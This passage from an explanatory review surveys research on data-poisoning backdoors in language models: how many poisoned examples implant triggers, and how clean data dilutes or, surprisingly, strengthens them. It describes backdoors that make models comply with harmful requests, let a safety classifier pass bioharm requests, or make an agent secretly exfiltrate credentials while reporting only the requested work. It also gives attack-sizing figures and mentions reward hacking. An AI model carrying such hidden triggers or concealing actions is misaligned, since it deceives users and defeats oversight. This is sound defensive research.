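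| Poisoned examples | Predicted success, 1,000 examples in total | Predicted success, 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

According to the fit, clean data weakens the attack when there are few poisoned examples, but the effect almost disappears by 40 poisoned examples. A developer who tested only strong attacks would therefore miss that dilution gives some protection against attacks near the threshold.

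Souly and colleagues warn against relying on the exact formula. Many functions behave similarly over the range they tested, and adding or removing a few data points can change which one the program finds. The result also depends on which mathematical operations the program is allowed to use. They asked for the simplest accurate formula that included the success rate, the poison count and the dataset size, so n may appear in the Llama formula partly because they looked for one that contained it. Their formula for the Pythia runs, however, has no n. The 86% ceiling is also approximate, since the Llama model described above reached 96%. The small effect of dataset size is therefore better supported than any particular number in the table, and the formula is no basis for predictions about datasets far larger than 100,000 examples.

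The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The backdoor for harmful requests again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, although GPT-3.5 needed more of them than Llama. They could not determine why because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. They also taught GPT-3.5 to switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The evidence is weakest for the largest dataset because the researchers ran most of its set-ups only once to limit cost.

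Pythia learned the same kind of switch from about 4,100 poisoned examples, in four batches of 1,024. The model and stage of training were different, and packing so many poisoned examples into each batch made them less effective, so the comparison does not isolate any one cause. But it shows that a count of poisoned examples found with one training procedure may be far off for another, even when the behavior is the same.

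Clean examples can also matter when they come before the poisoned ones. In most of the Llama runs, the researchers spread the poisoned examples throughout the dataset. When they put them all at the end of a 10,000-example run, 100 were enough to implant the backdoor but 20 were not, although 20 had been enough at the beginning. With a dataset of only 1,000 examples, and so less clean training beforehand, the model needed fewer poisoned examples at the end. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation, but they suggested that clean fine-tuning moves the model to a state from which the behavior is harder to learn. In Pythia, by contrast, earlier clean pretraining made no visible difference.

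The hundredfold increase also consisted of harmless instructions. Because these contained neither harmful requests nor the trigger, they were the kind of clean data least likely to make the model unlearn the backdoor.

### When clean examples resemble the poisoned ones

*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of clean data. A constitutional classifier is a model that flags harmful requests to an AI system. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open model, to recognize requests related to biological harm, and added poisoned examples that taught it to let such requests through when they contained a trigger.

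The experiments used about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 training examples, with 0, 8, 16 or 32 of them poisoned, and ran each combination three times. At all three sizes, 32 poisoned examples reliably produced a backdoor that worked almost every time. The number required stayed the same even though the poisoned share was three-quarters lower in the largest dataset than in the smallest.

The researchers then added one near-miss for every poisoned example, with an altered version of the trigger and the correct label, "harmful". Implanting the backdoor then took 256 poisoned examples instead of 32. The simplest rule the classifier could learn is to let through anything that looks roughly like the trigger. Near-misses are evidence against that rule, so the classifier has to learn to distinguish the exact trigger from similar ones.

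Other clean examples had no such effect. Bowers and colleagues added prompt injections, text meant to make a model ignore its instructions, to 1% of the harmful and 1% of the harmless training examples. The trigger somewhat resembled a prompt injection, but about 32 poisoned examples were still enough to implant the backdoor. Clean data seems to counteract the poison only when it closely resembles it, so adding more unrelated data does not have the same effect.

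The researchers also tested the backdoor on data for a classifier that Anthropic uses internally, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model and near-misses included. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 67 of 100 test inputs, and with 128 it worked on all 100. Each number comes from a single run, so the threshold is uncertain. But the experiment shows that about a hundred examples can be enough to backdoor a commercial model trained on a developer's own data.

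### Behaviors that need about a thousand examples

In *SilentCall* (September 2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues studied a more complicated behavior. They fine-tuned agents, which are models that carry out users' requests by running commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the model was supposed to carry out the request, run an extra command that sent the user's credentials elsewhere, and mention only the requested work in its reply.

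The researchers ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They considered the backdoor installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

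This is strong evidence that a large share is not enough on its own. Pallakonda and colleagues also grouped the runs by poison share and found that success did not rise steadily with it, but this is weaker evidence against share as the deciding factor. Success rose from 0 of 18 runs at shares below 15% to all 4 runs above 65%, and the only dip, from 22 of 48 runs at 25–35% to 6 of 17 at 35–45%, could easily be chance. The results at shares of 25–35% are better evidence than the dip. Nearly half of those runs succeeded, all with at least 750 poisoned examples, while runs with fewer than 750 failed at higher shares.

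The experiment tests the effect of clean data less thoroughly than the Llama runs. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Runs with more data also took more training steps, because every run made two passes through its dataset. All 161 runs used the same model and tested the same behavior.

Near the threshold, chance played a large part. The researchers trained on 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples with four different random seeds. The attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, but the final training losses differed by less than 0.01, so a developer could not have told from the loss which of these models had a working backdoor. The number of examples a backdoor needs is therefore the number at which success becomes likely, and a single run gives little evidence of what that number is.

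Models were more likely to limit the harmful behavior to the trigger when they were trained on enough clean examples. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor ran the extra command on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. A developer can notice the problem much more easily when the behavior also appears without the trigger.

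Pallakonda and colleagues used batches of 32, as Souly and colleagues did for Llama, but made two passes through the data instead of one. By the kη/B argument, each poisoned example should have had more effect, yet the model needed roughly 25 to 30 times as many. The models, learning rates and standards of success differed, but a large part of the gap probably comes from the behavior being taught. The Llama model had to comply with a request, which it could already do, whereas the agent had to add a specific, unrelated command to its normal work. Each poisoned conversation also had a clean version, identical except for the trigger and the extra command, so the clean data may have counteracted the poisoned data much as the near-misses did for the classifier.

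In other experiments, tens of poisoned examples were enough to implant simpler behaviors. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The success rate leveled off at about 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of model or dataset size. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length instead of a phrase as the trigger, and achieved an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples.

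The complexity of the trigger also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes tests that used between 30 and 10,000 examples and triggers ranging from a single token to much more complex ones. For the most complex triggers, the model failed to learn the backdoor accurately in most runs, even with 10,000 examples.

| Experiment | What the model had to learn | Dataset sizes | Poisoned examples needed |
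|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 6 to 260 billion tokens | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Complying with harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | About 30 for 80% success (fitted) |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Switching to German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| Bowers and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Not flagging harmful requests | About 8,000 to 33,000 examples | About 32, or 256 with near-misses |
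| Pallakonda and colleagues | Running an extra command | About 800 to 6,400 examples | At least 750, usually 1,000 or more |

Even for a fixed behavior, trigger and dataset, the number of poisoned examples does not determine whether a backdoor succeeds. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same clean data and the same number of poisoned examples, changing only which examples they poisoned. Across three backdoors, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most studies choose examples at random, so their thresholds describe a typical set, and a smaller but more effective set could work. A model that resists 30 randomly chosen poisoned examples may therefore still be vulnerable to a different 30.

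### Do larger models learn from less poison?

In the 72 runs by Souly and colleagues, larger models were mostly trained on more data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues instead kept the dataset at 5,000 examples and varied only the model in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data in which up to 2% of the examples (100) were poisoned. With a fixed dataset size, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share, but it isolates the effect of model size.

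The researchers used three kinds of poison. One taught models to answer harmful requests, one gave them a political bias, and one taught them to write insecure code when a trigger was present. They measured how much each model's behavior changed from before fine-tuning to after. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the harmful answers and the political bias. The insecure code was the only backdoor of the three, and larger models also tended to learn more of it, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

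Unlike in the other families, the larger models in Google's Gemma 2 family seemed to learn less from the poison than the smaller ones. Without Gemma 2, the trend was also significant for the backdoor in every pass through the data except the first. That is weaker evidence than a trend across all eight families, since the researchers singled out Gemma 2 after seeing its results. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its training method may have protected the larger models, or that its smallest model was unusually easy to poison.

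It is also unclear why larger models learn more from poisoned data. They may learn more from every example, which would apply to backdoors too. Alternatively, fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models, which would explain the harmful answers but not a switch to gibberish or German.

A comparison of two Qwen 2.5 models in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. The 7-billion-parameter model acquired a backdoor from fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, although each count for the larger model rests on one to three runs. If larger models do learn more from each poisoned example, the count in pretraining could stay constant because dilution weakens the poison slightly and model size offsets this. Souly and colleagues similarly note that if extra clean data weakens the poison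 even a little, their results imply that larger models are easier to poison.

None of these experiments shows what happens when a frontier model is pretrained. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not continue at larger scales. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), success rose with model size, but only between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The pretraining experiments that varied the number of poisoned documents also used simple behaviors, producing gibberish and switching languages. A behavior as complicated as the one in *SilentCall* might need far more than 250 poisoned documents in pretraining, even if that number did not grow with the amount of clean data.

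## When does more clean data protect a model?

The near-misses that Bowers and colleagues added suggest that clean data protects a model mainly when it contradicts the unwanted behavior. This would explain why the share matters for some behaviors and the count for others. Ordinary text teaches a model how to respond to ordinary inputs, but it contains nothing about inputs with a rare trigger. The explanation fits several experiments in which dilution worked, but not all of them, because models also forget inserted passages and fail to learn invented facts when the clean text is unrelated to them.

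### Clean data that pushes back

Suppose that k poisoned examples show an unwanted behavior and m clean examples show normal behavior, all on inputs that the model treats alike. If the model gives the unwanted behavior a probability of p on such inputs, its total loss on these examples is

−k log p − m log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where k/p = m/(1 − p), so a model that trains for long enough ends up with

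p = k / (k + m)

For 250 poisoned examples, this simplified illustration gives:

| Clean examples | Probability of the behavior if it has no trigger | Probability after a trigger that clean data never contains |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50% | 100% |
| 2,250 | 10% | 100% |
| 24,750 | 1% | 100% |

If the behavior has no trigger, every clean example of the same kind of input counts toward m. For a backdoor, only clean examples that contain the trigger count, so m stays at zero. The poisoned examples still have to move the model toward 100%, and by the kη/B argument, how far they move it depends on how many there are. Clean examples with an altered trigger also count toward m until the classifier can tell the altered trigger from the real one.

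Behaviors without a trigger do seem sensitive to dilution. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs that have no apparent connection to it. For instance, training on number strings from a teacher that favors owls can make the student favor them too. Clarke and colleagues report a finding by Schrodi and colleagues (2025) that the effect nearly disappeared when 25% of the data came from an unbiased teacher. The other 75% came from the biased teacher, so the formula would predict a much smaller drop. Push-back explains why the effect shrank, but not why it shrank so much. The trait may reach the student through faint statistical patterns that a little contrary data can cancel.

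Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, developed a related attack that also works between different model families. They told a teacher model to love an entity such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary instructions concisely. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the entity or favor it. Students fine-tuned on the remaining answers still named the entity much more often when asked for their favorite religion, country or leader.

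Draganov and colleagues tested dilution by fine-tuning Gemma-3 students on datasets of 5,000 or 10,000 examples with different shares of poison. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. They concluded that success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

That comparison alone cannot distinguish a share rule from a count rule. The share was 40% in both datasets, so a share rule predicts equal success. A count rule predicts it too if 2,000 poisoned examples already produce the full effect, because another 2,000 would then add nothing. To separate the two rules, an experiment would have to keep the same 2,000 poisoned examples and change only the amount of clean data. The researchers drew their conclusion from a wider set of mixtures, but their larger dataset was only twice the size of the smaller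 one, compared with a hundredfold range in the Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Draganov and colleagues also found that poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, were far more effective at implanting the sentiment than poisoned answers to narrow prompts, such as arithmetic questions. When they combined the open-ended poisoned answers with either clean examples or narrow poisoned answers, the mixture with clean examples was significantly less effective. The clean examples may have pushed back against the sentiment while the narrow poisoned answers did not. Draganov and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that the narrow answers carried a little poison of their own. Training on the same number of open-ended poisoned answers alone would help to decide between these explanations, since removing the clean examples should strengthen the effect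 only if they were pushing back.

The researchers also made a version with a trigger. Students trained on it favored Catholicism more when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. They used 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples and did not vary the mixture. A direct test of the push-back explanation would teach the same sentiment with and without a trigger, keep the poison count fixed, and add increasing amounts of clean data. If the explanation is right, the version without a trigger should weaken much faster. None of these studies included this test. The near-miss experiment comes closest because it varied the kind of clean data, but its backdoor always had a trigger. The evidence is good that clean data matters more when it resembles the poison, but only indirect that the lack of a trigger makes a behavior depend on the poison's share of the data.

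Medical misinformation has no trigger and works at a tiny share of the training data, but it is not a clear counterexample, because a tiny share can still be thousands of articles. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) mixed false medical articles into pretraining data. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes their main result: replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. That is only 0.001% of the tokens, but it took 2,000 articles, eight times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. According to their supplement, Alber and colleagues also trained smaller models on 31.4 billion tokens with 0.5% poison. At an average of 600 tokens per article, each of these models was trained on the equivalent of about 260,000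 false articles.

Push-back can explain the result if only clean text about vaccines counters misinformation about vaccines. If, for illustration, such text makes up 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens, the million false tokens would be about 1% of the text about vaccines, a thousand times their share of the whole corpus. Adding clean text about other subjects would not change this 1% share. The supplement shows that some medical terms, such as those for depression and stroke, are far more common in the corpus than the names of particular drugs, so there should be less clean text to counter false claims about a rarely mentioned drug. However, Alber and colleagues' main result concerns a single mixture and a modest increase in harm, so it does not show how the harm would change with more clean data.

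### Inserted text that fades

The cleanest evidence for dilution comes from verbatim memorization. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight language models from scratch, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion training tokens. For each of the four combinations, they trained one standard model and one with extra texts in its data, including book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions.

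The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched an inserted text, so that the copy counts were accurate. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Because both corpora contained the same copies, the experiment isolates the effect of dilution far better than the *Phantom Transfer* comparison.

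On nearly all the tests, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion, so a text usually needed more copies in the larger corpus to be memorized equally well. Increasing model size had the opposite effect, since the 8-billion-parameter models memorized texts from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones.

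Dilution did not protect the model from texts that appeared many times. In the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues compared the loss on passages they had inserted from little-known books with the loss on similar passages they had left out. In random pairs of one inserted and one omitted passage, the inserted passage had the lower loss 54% of the time after one copy, barely better than chance. This rose to 73% after 16 copies and 99.6% after 64.

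The researchers then trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, putting all the copies into one half or one quarter of training. The number of copies and their overall share of the data were therefore the same in every run. The final model had not memorized the copies if they appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training. Earlier versions of the models had learned texts that the final versions had forgotten, so forgetting explains part of this difference.

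These timing runs suggest why a larger corpus reduces memorization. Spreading the same copies over five times as much text leaves longer gaps between them, so the model has more time to forget a text before seeing it again. The copies' share of the corpus matters here because it determines the spacing.

Clean data can weaken what a model has learned without showing it the opposite. Ordinary web text does not contradict a passage from an obscure novel or the birthday of an invented person, so push-back in the narrow sense does not explain why a model forgets them. But training on that text still changes the parameters that store both, and *Don't Forget!* found that it can push the model away from memorized texts.

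Wei and colleagues recommend dilution to protect sensitive data and suggest that ways to reduce memorization may also help against poisoning. The backdoor experiments give little support for using dilution against poisoning. One plausible reason is that a passage contains many specific details, any of which the model can lose, while poisoned examples all reinforce the same simple rule. The memorization and backdoor experiments also measured different things, so a backdoor could remain fully effective even as the model's memory of each poisoned document faded.

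### Facts that compete for capacity

Sometimes a model never learns rare material, no matter how many times it appears. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people with educational web text. Each biography gave five facts, such as a birth date and an employer, in varied wording. They counted a fact as learned if the model could correctly complete a sentence about it.

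A 70-million-parameter model trained with 320,000 biographies learned almost nothing from them when they made up 10% to 25% of its training tokens. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy at a 30% share but reached 80% accuracy when the share rose to 40%. Similarly sharp thresholds appeared in Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and in a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

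More training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended training to 512 billion tokens at a share of 20%. Each biography then appeared about 3,000 times in the smaller model's training and about 200 times in the larger one's, but both models still learned almost none of the facts. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that depends only on how many times an example appears.

Under the count rule, a model needs a fixed number of exposures to each fact, so halving the share should double the training time. The smaller model roughly followed this pattern at shares above 40%, but below that the required time grew much faster. At 25%, it was more than twice what even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted.

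Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack. The model can store a limited amount of information, and training favors whatever reduces the average loss most. Let r be the share of biographies in the mixture and p the frequency of each fact among them. Storing one more bit about the facts reduces the average loss by rp. Storing one more bit about web text reduces it by (1 − r)v, where v is the benefit of that bit on web text alone. The model should spend capacity on the facts only if

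rp > (1 − r)v

All the facts are equally frequent, so they become worth storing at almost the same point, which makes the transition sharp. Below that point, the model should not learn them even if it has enough capacity to store them all, because it gains more from learning web text.

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so v is lower. If the loss on web text falls with model size M in proportion to M^(−α), then v falls in proportion to M^(−(α+1)). The lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning follows the same law:

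threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The researchers estimated from losses on web text that α was 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They then trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at widely varying frequencies, recorded where accuracy fell below 80%, and observed an exponent of 1.152. With that exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. Existing Llama, Qwen and Gemma models showed a similar trend on questions about real people and things, although the researchers had to use Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact occurred in training.

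Web text does not contradict facts about invented people, so this mechanism does not involve push-back. It also depends on how often each fact appears rather than on the biographies' overall share of the data. In one experiment, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers discarded nearly half of them but kept the same overall share, accuracy across the full set rose to about 40%, because each remaining biography now appeared often enough for the model to learn it. Poisoned examples usually all teach one rule, so each one makes that rule more frequent. This may be why a backdoor can succeed at 0.00016% of the data while a large set of separate facts fails at 20%.

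Competition for capacity could produce the constant count that Souly and colleagues found in pretraining. Their largest model had about 22 times as many parameters as their smallest, and the poison share of its training data was about 22 times lower. If the exponent of 1.152 also applied to backdoors, the threshold frequency would have fallen further, by a factor of about 35, so a count that was sufficient for the smallest model would also be sufficient for the largest. This calculation is only an illustration, because Gu and colleagues did not test backdoors and their theory describes models that have trained long enough to use their capacity optimally. Competition for capacity also cannot explain why dilution made so little difference in models of a fixed size, unless the poison stayed above the threshold in all those runs.

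### A backdoor that seemed to need 5% of the data

An earlier experiment suggested that the share can matter even for a behavior with a trigger. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a common two-stage form of post-training. First, people choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices how to score responses. Then a chat model generates responses, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The researchers altered some of the human choices so that the reward model would give harmful responses higher scores whenever a trigger was present.

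The reward model was easy to poison. A clean 7-billion-parameter model scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs with the trigger. With 212 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data, that share fell to 42.5%. The backdoor was much harder to implant in the chat model. It appeared only when the poison share reached 5%, or about 2,100 examples, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning 3% of the prompts and running two passes of reinforcement learning instead of one. The backdoor worked, but less well than with 5% poisoned and one pass, even though the chat model was trained on poisoned prompts more often (about 2,550 times, compared with 2,100). They took this as a sign that the share of poisoned prompts mattered more than how many times the model was trained on them.

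This inference is weak because the second pass repeated only the reinforcement learning. The reward model had still been trained on fewer poisoned examples, and it scored the safer response higher in 38% of triggered pairs, compared with 28% when 5% of the examples were poisoned. The chat model may have learned less because its rewards were less corrupted. The total amount of data was also fixed, so the number and share of poisoned examples always rose together. The experiment shows that about 2,100 poisoned examples were enough in a dataset of that size, but not whether ten times as much clean data would have stopped them from working.

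The clean prompts did not contain the trigger, so push-back on ordinary inputs cannot explain why the chat model was so resistant. But these prompts were the same kind of request as the triggered ones, so they may have acted somewhat like near-misses. The two-stage procedure offers another explanation, because an attacker who corrupts people's choices does not control what the chat model writes during reinforcement learning. The chat model must produce a harmful response to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reward it, and more poisoned prompts give it more chances to do so.

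### Damage to a model's overall quality

Poisoned data can also make a model worse at ordinary language without teaching it any particular behavior. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained matched pairs of models, one on clean data and the other with a fraction ε of its tokens corrupted. The relative increase in the poisoned model's perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law, Cε^a. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

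A simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. Consider a model with one parameter, at a distance x from its best value on clean data. Near that value, the clean loss rises as ½hx², like the side of a bowl, and h measures how steep the bowl is. The poison pulls the parameter away with a force of εg. Clean data pushes back with a force of hx, so the two balance at x = εg/h. The clean loss has then risen by

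½h(εg/h)² = ε²g² / 2h

If damage grew with the square of the poison share, cutting that share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth model generally gives this quadratic relationship, so a fractional exponent generally requires a different kind of model.

They propose that the cause is data in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. Suppose a learner limits the influence of extreme examples to a cap τ. A low cap discards useful information, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−β). A high cap lets in more poison, which causes an error proportional to ετ^γ. The best compromise makes the two errors similar in size, and the loss on clean data then rises in proportion to

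ε^(2β/(β+γ))

This exponent is always below 2. If β equals γ, the exponent is 1, so cutting the poison share to a tenth cuts the damage only to a tenth. Dilution still helps, but much less than the simple theory predicts.

The amount of data also affects the exponent. Halder and colleagues solved a simplified model exactly. For one setting of how common extreme examples are, the exponent is 1/2 when the number of parameters stays in fixed proportion to the number of training examples, and 1 when examples far outnumber parameters. Reducing the poison share to a hundredth of its original value would then cut the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second.

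The pretraining runs do not separate the effect of the share of poisoned tokens from the effect of their count, because each pair of models had the same token budget and a larger share always meant more poisoned tokens. Halder and colleagues also used larger shares than most backdoor studies and did not measure any backdoors. They hypothesize that limited training time acts as the cap in real language models, because training stops before the parameters have settled in directions where h is small. They assume that language models have many such directions.

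When h is small, clean data does little to counteract the poison. The link between a rare trigger and a behavior may be an extreme case, since h would be close to zero if no clean text contained the trigger or anything like it. The poison's effect would then build up with each poisoned example instead of settling at a level that depends on the poison's share of the data.

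## Can clean data make a weak poison stronger?

In the experiments so far, extra clean data either weakened an implanted behavior or had little effect on it. Clarke and colleagues reported an exception in November 2026. A model learned little or nothing from their poisoned examples alone, but acquired a backdoor when they mixed in clean examples of the same kind. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

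### German answers from lists of numbers

The main experiment adds a trigger to subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues instructed the teacher, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then gave it prompts that contained a particular user name, the trigger, and asked it to continue a list of numbers. They kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

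The student was another copy of Qwen3-8B. After fine-tuning it, the researchers asked it everyday questions and counted the German answers. A student trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never answered in German, even when the question contained the trigger. With 100,000 clean examples added, the student answered 72% of the questions containing the trigger in German and none of the others.

Every run made ten passes through its dataset, so larger mixtures also meant more training steps. To rule out the extra steps as the cause, the researchers trained students on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, and still got no German answers. Even with 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, the rate of German answers never exceeded 4%. These controls cover only the largest mixture. The effect didn't require repetition, since students that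 saw 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples only once reached 84%.

Another set of runs kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied only the poison share. The rate was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% was poisoned. In an independent repeat, the rate was 36.7% at that share and peaked when 35% was poisoned. The rise and fall therefore seems real, but the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

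Clean data could not make up for too little poison. With 100,000 clean examples and batches of 128, 400 poisoned examples had no effect, while 500 produced German answers to 18% of triggered questions on average. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, even 500 had no effect, although by the kη/B argument smaller batches should make the poison stronger. The effect began roughly where an average batch contained one poisoned example, but that cannot be a strict requirement, because 1,500 poisoned examples still worked among 400,000 clean ones, when an average batch contained only about half a poisoned example.

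Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, showed the same pattern. With 15,000 poisoned examples, its backdoor rate rose from 0% to 98.7% as the researchers added clean data. But Gemma could also learn the backdoor from poison alone, with enough examples. Its rate was 10% to 30% with 50,000 poisoned examples and 100% with 200,000. Clean data was therefore necessary for Gemma only when the number of poisoned examples was between a few thousand and about 50,000.

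### Birds, reward hacking and digits

Subliminal learning is an unusual way to acquire a behavior, so Clarke and colleagues looked for the effect in other settings. In one experiment, the examples answered requests for a bird species with American bird names from a single book. The poisoned examples used names that had gone out of use since 1838, while the clean examples used names that are still current. Training on the outdated names can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century.

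Another experiment involved reward hacking, which means satisfying a stated grading criterion while ignoring its purpose. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for an unwanted behavior to the training prompts so that the model learns less of it. Clarke and colleagues used a prompt with such a request as the trigger. Their poisoned examples were reward-hacking answers under that prompt, and their clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. They measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to other questions, for instance by encouraging something dangerous.

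They also trained a small image classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 that had a small mark and were mislabeled as 7. They tested whether the mark would also make the classifier read a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7.

| Behavior when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With similar clean data | With other clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72% | 0% |
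| Answering as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 0.5% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 6.0% to 9.7% |
| Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | 6.2% |

The figures for other clean data come from separate runs, some with different amounts of poison. In the language experiments, this data was general instructions, coding tasks, or science and math questions. In the image experiment, it was correctly labeled images of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9.

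The reward-hacking effect is the smallest, and the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. But all of these runs used 970 examples and the same number of steps, so extra training cannot explain the increase. The mixture that reached 15.7% contained only 194 poisoned examples, a fifth as many as the all-poison dataset. The classifier runs also had a fixed length, so each poisoned digit came up about 38 times without clean data and about 8 times with 9,000 clean digits. The backdoor was still much stronger with the clean digits.

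The bird-name percentages are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers it had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Even if half of the counted answers were misjudged, the increase would still be large.

Mixing in unrelated data does not reliably prevent the effect, because a little similar data can be enough. In one German experiment with 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean number lists, the rate was 33.6%. Replacing half of the clean lists with general instructions lowered it to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers. Replacing all of them lowered it to zero.

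Clean data had a different effect when the poison already worked on its own. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice made 19% to 25% of its answers to other questions misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instructions reduced this to 3.4% to 6.4%, about the same as the original model. But when the poisoned examples had a trigger, the same dilution left 49% to 54% of answers misaligned on prompts with the trigger, and barely more than the original model's rate on prompts without it. This is close to the direct test of the push-back explanation that earlier studies lacked, and the result supports that explanation. However, there were only two runs per setting, and the trigger was itself an instruction to behave maliciously, which may have raised the rate.

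### Why the trigger gets the credit

Every poisoned number list contains both the task and the trigger, so the poisoned examples don't show which one goes with the German trait. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the student associates the trait with the task, because the task is much more prominent than the name used as the trigger. Everyday questions don't contain the number task, so the trait doesn't appear there. Clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the trigger.

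The digit classifier fits this account well. After training on the poison alone, it read 83.5% of digits from 0 to 4 as 7 even without the mark, so it had tied the wrong label to the digits themselves. Adding clean digits to the training data removed that mistake. The researchers also measured how an instruction to answer in German changes the original model's internal activity, and compared this change with the activity of two German-number students. In the student trained only on poison, activity had moved about 14% as far in the same direction with the trigger and 7% as far without it. In the student trained on a mixture, it had moved about 80% as far with the trigger and very little without it.

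This also explains why the near-misses that Bowers and colleagues used had the opposite effect. Clean number lists contain only the task, so they are evidence against the task, while near-misses are evidence against the trigger because they contain something close to it.

Clarke and colleagues put the idea into a ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalizing large coefficients. In simplified form, let t be the fraction of the trait that the student credits to the task, and s the fraction it credits to the trigger. The student chooses the values that minimize

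n_p(1 − t − s)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·s²

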